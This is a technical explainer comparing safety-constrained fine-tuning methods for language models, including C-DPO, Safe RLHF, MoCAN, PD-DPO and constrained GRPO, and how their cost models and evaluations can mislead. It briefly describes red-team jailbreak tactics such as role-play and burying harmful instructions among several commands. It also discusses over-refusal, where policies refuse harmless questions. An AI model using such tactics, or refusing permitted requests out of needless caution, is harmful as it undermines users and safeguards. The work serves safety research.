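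The average also depends on the mix of prompts, so adding harmless questions to the test set would lower it without making any answer to a harmful question safer.

### When the same models train and grade

C-DPO uses the same reward model and cost model to label the pairs, compute the averages that set $\lambda$ and select the policy, and score the result on test prompts. Liu and colleagues chose these models partly to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. But testing on new prompts can't reveal a consistent error in the cost model. If the model doesn't assign a higher cost to some type of harm, relabeling doesn't penalize that harm, $\lambda$ doesn't rise, and the final test doesn't detect it. Training can worsen the problem by favoring responses whose harm the model underestimates. The test result is therefore good evidence that the loop controls the cost score, but weaker evidence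 that the policy is safe.

Pandit and colleagues report serious errors in the cost model from Safe RLHF. In their examples, it scored a response that only advised calling a locksmith as unsafe, and did the same to a refusal, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, the cost model marked only 94 as safe, and human experts agreed with 86 of those. Their own classifier marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed with 714. So the older model seems to mark far too many safe responses as unsafe, but it is usually right when it marks a response as safe.

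These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 95.6% agreement on safety labels that Ji, Liu and colleagues found for BeaverTails. Pandit and colleagues used their own prompts, including jailbreaks, which may explain part of the difference. Their example scores also lie between 0 and 1, unlike the raw costs in C-DPO, so a mismatch between the scale and the threshold may have contributed to the difference.

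They also offer a less convincing theoretical explanation. With $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues print, every comparison comes with the safety labels of both responses, so the label terms outnumber the comparisons two to one for any $k$.

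In C-DPO, false alarms would raise the measured cost and push $\lambda$ higher than necessary. The policy would become less helpful and learn to avoid certain words even when they are harmless.

### Independent checks

The easiest check is to use a different scorer, but it may not be fully independent. A second cost model trained on BeaverTails may make the same errors as the first. A general-purpose model used as a judge has other weaknesses. In their work on choosing among sampled responses, Chittepu and colleagues found that changing $\lambda$ clearly affected the scores from the Beaver reward and cost models but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities and recommend the Beaver models for checking the constraint.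 That is plausible, but the same result could mean that raising $\lambda$ changes the Beaver scores more than it changes the actual safety of the answers. Human ratings of the same responses would show which explanation is right.

Adversarial prompts test whether safety holds when users try to get around it. Pandit and colleagues tried 120 new jailbreak prompts and counted 106 safe answers from their policy and 22 from Safe RLHF. They scored the answers with the same classifier they had used to train their policy, so this comparison is circular in the same way as C-DPO's. Their human evaluations are better evidence, and these also favored their policy.

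*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* provides a cleaner test by evaluating models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts that was not used to train or select them. GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF's answer less harmful than the starting model's in 68% of comparisons and more harmful in 12%. So training against a learned cost can improve safety on new prompts, according to a separate judge. C-DPO has no comparable test. Its paper shows sample answers to a few prompts from an 83-prompt safety set, but no scores from people or a second model.

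A policy can pass all these checks by refusing too often, so the test should also include harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, which revealed SafeDPO's extra refusals, has 250 of them. The result also depends on the judge. Pandit and colleagues' human judges counted 221 of Safe RLHF's answers to these prompts as correct non-refusals, while Safe RLHF's cost model counted 18.

### Constraints stricter than an average

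#### A pessimistic average

HC-RLHF also applies a margin during training by limiting the average cost plus $K$ times the standard deviation. In C-DPO, the multiplier update could simply use this larger number. Relabeling would have to change too, because a response now affects the spread as well as the average. With $\bar c$ and $s$ the average and standard deviation from the last round, the cost in the combined score becomes

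$$c + K\,\frac{c^2 - 2\bar c\,c}{2s}.$$

This adds an extra penalty for responses whose cost is far above the average. When $K$ is large, however, it can favor the more harmful of two very safe responses. At $K = 0.5$, the penalty falls as cost rises for responses more than two standard deviations below the average, so the rule would pick the more harmful of two such responses with equal rewards.

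#### The worst responses

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Risk-averse* versions of RLHF, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them, maximize the average reward of the worst $\alpha$ of responses. Applied to cost, CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c) = \min_u\Big\{u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,c-u)\big]\Big\},$$

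and the best $u$ is the cost that only a share $\alpha$ of responses exceed. If C-DPO's costs were normal, the worst tenth would average about 29, so a CVaR limit of zero would be far stricter than the present one.

Each round of the loop would set $u$ from the measured costs and relabel the pairs with $\max(0, c-u)/\alpha$ in place of $c$. Reward alone would then determine the preference between two responses whose costs are both below $u$. The estimate would be noisier because, with $\alpha = 0.1$, it would use only 400 of the 4,000 responses.

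#### The whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the full distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses do not exceed. First-order stochastic dominance requires $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, so that the new policy is at least as safe at every level from its mildest responses to its worst. The method, called RAD, replaces this with a single number:

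$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weight $w(q)$ sets which part of the distribution counts most, and putting it all on the highest costs gives a version of CVaR.

This constraint is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores any levels at which the policy got worse. With equal weights, a policy that lowers the milder half of its costs by 20 reaches $\kappa = 10$ even if its worst responses become more harmful. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the equally weighted constraint. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the ignored cost increases vanish, and report that these typically shrink during training. A separate limit on these increases would enforce dominance directly.

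The results fit this analysis. The share of responses scored as safe was 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for equally weighted RAD and 97% for the CVaR version of RAD. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so the policy with the lowest average cost may not have the highest share of safe responses. On HarmBench, the CVaR version had a small lead over Safe RLHF, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 25%.

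To use RAD's constraint, C-DPO would have to sort the measured costs instead of averaging them, and recompute each response's penalty in every round. The formula for the best policy at a fixed $\lambda$ would no longer apply directly, because it requires the constraint to be a plain average over responses.

#### Every response

Applying the limit to every possible response would prevent some responses from offsetting violations by others. Du and colleagues consider the resulting problem hard to solve with neural networks, and Pandit and colleagues expect training on the single worst violation to be brittle. SafeDPO approximates this stricter limit by swapping labels, which removes the multiplier update. *BSO* (2026) points out that SafeDPO's extra safety margin is a heuristic that does not follow from the constrained problem.

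### Diagnosing a run

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ keeps growing | The limit is out of reach, or $\lambda$ has passed the highest flip point | Cap $\lambda$; add pairs that contain safe answers; train longer; loosen the limit |
| $\lambda$ falls below zero | The limit is loose and the update has no floor | Clip $\lambda$ at zero |
| $\lambda$ cycles | The step is too large, or hard labels flip many pairs at once | Use a smaller step or soft labels |
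| Cost passes in training but fails on new prompts | Lucky selection, reused training prompts, or a different mix of prompts | Test one chosen policy on fresh prompts with a confidence bound |
| Average cost passes but people find harmful answers | Safe answers offset harmful ones, or the cost model misses the harm | Report the share of unsafe answers; limit the worst costs; use another judge |
| The policy refuses harmless questions | The cost model reacts to sensitive words, or $\lambda$ is too high | Test on XSTest; retrain the cost model on safe answers that contain such words; recheck $\lambda$ |

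## How the method compares with PPO-Lagrangian Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF solves the constrained problem with PPO and updates $\lambda$ as the policy trains, a combination known as PPO-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues report that C-DPO earns a higher reward than a Safe RLHF model under the same safety constraint. Their scores support this for the models they tested, but those models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish which training method is better.

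### How Safe RLHF updates the policy

PPO trains on responses sampled from the current policy. Dai and colleagues sample two responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score each complete response. To estimate how each token affected these scores, PPO uses critics, networks that predict the score still to come at each point in the response. Safe RLHF needs these predictions for both reward and cost. A token's advantage is how much the outcome exceeded the critic's prediction. Training makes tokens with a high reward advantage more likely and tokens with a high cost advantage less likely.

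The KL penalty enters token by token, half through the reward and half through the cost:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(a_t|x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})}, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(a_t|x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are zero except at the last token, where they equal the scores of the whole response. With $\mathcal L_R$ and $\mathcal L_C$ as the PPO losses computed from the two advantages, the policy minimizes

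$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\mathcal L_R - \lambda\,\mathcal L_C\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{PTX}}.$$

The last term is a supervised loss on ordinary instruction-following examples, which helps the model keep its general abilities.

PPO also clips its loss so that one batch can't change the policy too much. (As printed, both losses use the same clipping formula although cost enters with the opposite sign, so the clip doesn't limit how far a batch can push down a costly response. Clipping the combined advantage would fix this.)

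Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives reward the weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost the weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. These add up to one, so the updates don't grow with $\lambda$. The division also changes the problem slightly. Leaving out the supervised term and adding up the rest, PPO at a fixed $\lambda$ maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb E[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb E[c]}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

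Safe RLHF's optimal policy maximizes the combined score $r-\lambda c$ with a KL penalty weighted by $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. C-DPO weights the penalty by $\beta$ at every $\lambda$. Both methods use $\beta = 0.1$, so their optimization problems match only at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 3$, Safe RLHF penalizes distance from the reference policy twice as strongly as C-DPO does.

The multiplier follows the rule

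$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\mathcal J_C(\theta_k).$$

$\mathcal J_C(\theta_k)$ is the average cost of the current policy minus the cost limit, and Dai and colleagues estimate it from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. The update follows the logarithmic rule discussed earlier, so each change in $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$. In the first cycle, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. An average cost 5 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.05 in one update, and ten such updates nearly double it.

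### Three cycles with new data

Dai and colleagues run this procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each cycle, the latest model writes three to six responses per prompt, crowdworkers label them, and the researchers train new reward and cost models before running PPO again. The model from the previous cycle becomes the new reference policy.

Before the second and third cycles, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or list the advantages of something harmful, and others hid a harmful instruction among several commands. The model sometimes refused and gave harmful information in the same answer. The second and third cycles also lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3.

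On the researchers' evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% for Beaver-v3. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher than the starting model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating it about 89% and 80% of the time. More labels, new attacks, better-matched score models and PPO all contributed to these large gains, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

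C-DPO has no equivalent of these cycles, so it can't learn from a new kind of attack unless someone adds data. The new data in Safe RLHF's cycles probably also made its cost model's task harder. The model's accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first cycle to 84.5% in the second, and was 85.9% in the third.

### The two loops side by side

| Step | Safe RLHF | C-DPO |
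|---|---|---|
| Source of training responses | The current policy, throughout training | Stored pairs that another model wrote |
| What the policy learns from | The size of the reward and cost | Which response has the higher combined score |
| When $\lambda$ changes | Alongside the policy updates | Once per round, after DPO training |
| Cost estimate | Moving average of recent scores | 4,000 responses from the newly trained policy |
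| Rule for $\lambda$ | Changes $\ln\lambda$ | Changes $\lambda$ directly |
| Reference policy | Changes with each cycle | Always the supervised fine-tuned model |
| Models in memory during policy training | Policy, reference, reward model, cost model, critics | Policy and reference |

Safe RLHF updates $\lambda$ frequently, so it can correct the multiplier many more times than C-DPO can in its 15 rounds. But frequent updates also cause the lag between policy and multiplier described earlier. Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting errors in the slope of the dual function can lead to poor convergence.

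Training on the policy's own responses probably matters most when the stored pairs are poor, because PPO can reinforce a refusal as soon as the policy generates one. PPO also uses the size of each score, which hard labels discard.

Dai and colleagues tested whether updating $\lambda$ helps by training PPO on $r-\nu c$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared each model with the starting model. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is evidence that updating $\lambda$ helps in PPO, but it is a little puzzling because, by strong duality, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier should give the same optimal policy. Either the seven weights missed the right value, or how $\lambda$ changes during training affects a policy that PPO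 trains for a limited time.

### C-DPO's comparison with Beaver-v1

Liu and colleagues compared five models on 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set, with five responses to each prompt. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (C-DPO's starting model) | 1.78 (7.07) | 10.63 (19.72) |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 (6.15) | 12.45 (18.63) |
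| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 (6.01) | −11.64 (10.14) |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 (5.79) | −9.47 (12.41) |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 (5.59) | −0.58 (16.70) |

The differences between C-DPO and Beaver-v1 are too large to be explained by chance in the sampled responses. At $\lambda = 1$, the standard error of the 2.5-point reward difference would be below 0.2 even if all five responses to each prompt had the same score.

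Beaver-v1 and both C-DPO models are "under the same safety constraint" in that their average costs are below the limit of zero, but Beaver-v1 is 11.64 below it and C-DPO at $\lambda = 0.4$ is only 0.58 below. A model closer to the limit should get more reward, so the 3.9-point lead of C-DPO at $\lambda = 0.4$ is weak evidence about which training method is better.

C-DPO at $\lambda = 1$ is a better match for Beaver-v1. Liu and colleagues call its cost marginally higher than Beaver-v1's, which seems to understate the difference. Under the same normal approximation, 22% of this policy's responses are unsafe, compared with 13% of Beaver-v1's.

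C-DPO would probably still have the higher reward if the two models were equally safe. It loses about 0.15 points of reward for each unit of cost it removes. At that rate, a C-DPO model as safe as Beaver-v1 would have a reward of about 2.6, which is 2.2 points higher than Beaver-v1's. C-DPO would have to lose more than seven times as much reward per unit of cost to erase the lead.

#### Other reasons for the gap

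The two methods started from different models. C-DPO started from Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplies the test prompts. Beaver-v1 started from the original LLaMA fine-tuned on the general-purpose Alpaca dataset. Dai and colleagues suggest that switching to Llama 2 could improve results. Liu and colleagues don't report how Beaver-v1's starting model scores on their test, so readers can't compare how much each method improved its starting model.

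Safe RLHF's supervised term may also have limited Beaver-v1's reward, because it pulls the model toward the Alpaca examples. The term's weight was 8 in the first cycle, then 2 and 1 in the later cycles.

C-DPO uses the same two score models for training and grading. This doesn't obviously favor it over Safe RLHF, because Safe RLHF used those models too, according to Liu and colleagues.

Beaver-v1 comes from only the first cycle of Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues used it because the later models weren't yet available. They say in the appendix that C-DPO outperforms reinforcement learning across various datasets, but their numerical comparison uses one test set and one Safe RLHF model.

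A fair test would start both methods from the same model, use the same score models, adjust the limits until the measured costs match, and have a separate judge grade the answers. It would also repeat each training run, since the published results come from a single random seed.

### Later evidence from related methods

#### MoCAN

Huang and colleagues come closer to that test. They used MoCAN, which computes $\lambda$ first and then relabels once, to train the same Alpaca-7B model that Beaver-v1 started from, with the same reward and cost models. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, judging helpfulness on general requests and safety on safety prompts.

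Models trained at several values of $\lambda$ gave a curve of helpfulness against safety. At any level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested, which included Safe RLHF and ordinary DPO. This is the strongest evidence here that training on relabeled pairs can match or beat one cycle of PPO, because the starting model is the same and the judge is separate from the training scores.

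The comparison is still between a whole curve and one published Safe RLHF model, whose settings Huang and colleagues didn't tune. Kim and colleagues' much weaker results for MoCAN, described earlier, suggest that its performance also depends on the starting model. Because MoCAN samples its labels and never updates $\lambda$ during policy training, its success supports relabeling more than C-DPO's outer loop.

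#### PD-DPO

Du and colleagues compared PD-DPO with the stronger Beaver-v3 on two sets of prompts, using the first-cycle Beaver reward and cost models as graders. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, PD-DPO at fixed multipliers of 2, 3 and 4 beat most of the offline methods, including SafeDPO and PeCAN, was about level with P-SACPO, and lost to Beaver-v3. GPT-4's ratings on this set gave a similar result for PD-DPO at $\lambda = 3$.

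On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions, PD-DPO beat every other method, including Beaver-v3. This suggests that Beaver-v3's advantage may not extend to prompts unlike those it trained on. The graders scored helpfulness and harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that PD-DPO's answers were more truthful.

PD-DPO did worse than Beaver-v3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline training. Beaver-v3 had three cycles of new responses, labels and attacks, while PD-DPO learned from a fixed dataset. An offline method given the same new data in each cycle might close some of the gap.

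Neither Huang and colleagues nor Du and colleagues used C-DPO as a baseline, so their results show what related methods can do but don't confirm C-DPO's own scores.

### Memory and hardware

| Method | Reported hardware |
|---|---|
| C-DPO | One A100 with 40 GB |
| MoCAN | One GPU with 48 GB |
| PD-DPO, fixed $\lambda$ | One GH200 with 96 GB |
| PD-DPO, adaptive $\lambda$ | Four GH200s with 96 GB each |
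| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v3) | Eight A800s with 80 GB each |

Du and colleagues report the figure for Beaver-v3 and attribute it to the Safe RLHF team. Safe RLHF used 16 times as much total memory as C-DPO.

As a rough estimate, suppose Safe RLHF uses separate critics for reward and cost, and all six networks have 7 billion parameters. The weights of one frozen network take 14 GB at 16-bit precision. Fully training a network with the Adam optimizer takes about 112 GB, because the program also stores gradients and running averages for every parameter. Three trained networks (the policy and two critics) and three frozen ones therefore need about 380 GB, plus the memory for processing text.

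C-DPO avoids most of this, partly because it uses DPO and partly because it uses LoRA. LoRA trains so few parameters that memory use stays close to the 14 GB of the frozen weights, and switching off the added matrices recovers the reference policy. PPO can also use LoRA, so comparing C-DPO with LoRA to PPO without it overstates the saving from replacing reinforcement learning.

Memory use is also a poor measure of total computing time, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report the GPU hours needed to compare it. The hardware figures leave out the cost of human labels. Safe RLHF employed 70 crowdworkers, and C-DPO relied on similar work through an existing dataset and existing score models.

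### Constrained GRPO

Newer reinforcement learning methods use less memory than PPO because they remove the critics. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints and multipliers to GRPO.

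In the rough calculation above, removing both critics would cut Safe RLHF's memory from about 380 GB to 154 GB, but the policy would still have to generate a group of responses for every prompt throughout training.

#### Why the order of operations matters

Girgis and colleagues show that computing $r-\lambda c$ for each response and then standardizing the result makes the multipliers harder to control. The standard deviation of the combined score depends on $\lambda$, so changing the weight of one constraint also rescales the reward and all the other constraints.

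They instead standardize reward and cost separately and combine the results:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda_C\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \lambda_R+\lambda_C = 1.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the averages within the group, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations. As in Safe RLHF, the weights on reward and cost add up to one.

Suppose that within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the cost has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. Combining them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 before standardizing gives the standardized reward an effective weight of 0.67 and the standardized cost 0.74. Standardizing each one first keeps the weights at 0.9 and 0.1.

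This makes the weights independent of the score models' scales, which also affect C-DPO's $\lambda$. But it no longer solves exactly the original Lagrangian problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. If the costs in one group differ by 0.1 and those in another by 20, standardizing gives both groups an equally strong cost signal. With a learned cost model, training could therefore give too much weight to meaningless differences between safe answers.

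Girgis and colleagues avoid this by assigning a cost of 1 to a violation and 0 otherwise, so the limit becomes a permitted rate of violations. This is easier to interpret than an average cost score. However, a group provides no cost signal when every response in it violates the constraint, because all its costs are equal.

#### Results

One experiment used grade-school math problems. The reward favored short answers, while constraints required correct answers in the right format. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

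| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combine first | GRPO, standardize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4%, 347 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 billion | 64.2%, 753 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 billion | 89.1%, 328 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

Standardizing first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size. It clearly beat PPO-Lagrangian on the two smaller models, and on the largest it matched PPO-Lagrangian's accuracy with shorter answers.

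The results on a driving benchmark were closer. Constrained GRPO scored 0.774 against 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian in real scenes, but 0.516 against 0.536 in synthetic ones. Neither method met the target of satisfying each of three safety constraints 99% of the time in either set of scenes.

These experiments make constrained GRPO a promising replacement for PPO, but they don't test it on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Programs can check a math answer or detect a simulated collision far more reliably than a learned model can judge harm.

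### When to use each approach

C-DPO suits a team with one GPU, reliable score models and stored pairs that already contain good safe answers. If the team has the compute to sample many responses from the reference policy, MoCAN is a better first choice because it trains only one policy per limit. PD-DPO makes more sense when the team has human harmlessness labels and a helpful model but no good reward model.

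Online reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources when the stored responses don't contain the behavior the policy should learn, or when developers expect to keep finding new attacks. Constrained GRPO uses fewer resources than PPO-Lagrangian, so it is the better option to try first, particularly if a program can check the constraints. But PPO-Lagrangian has the stronger record on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Beaver-v3 as the main example.
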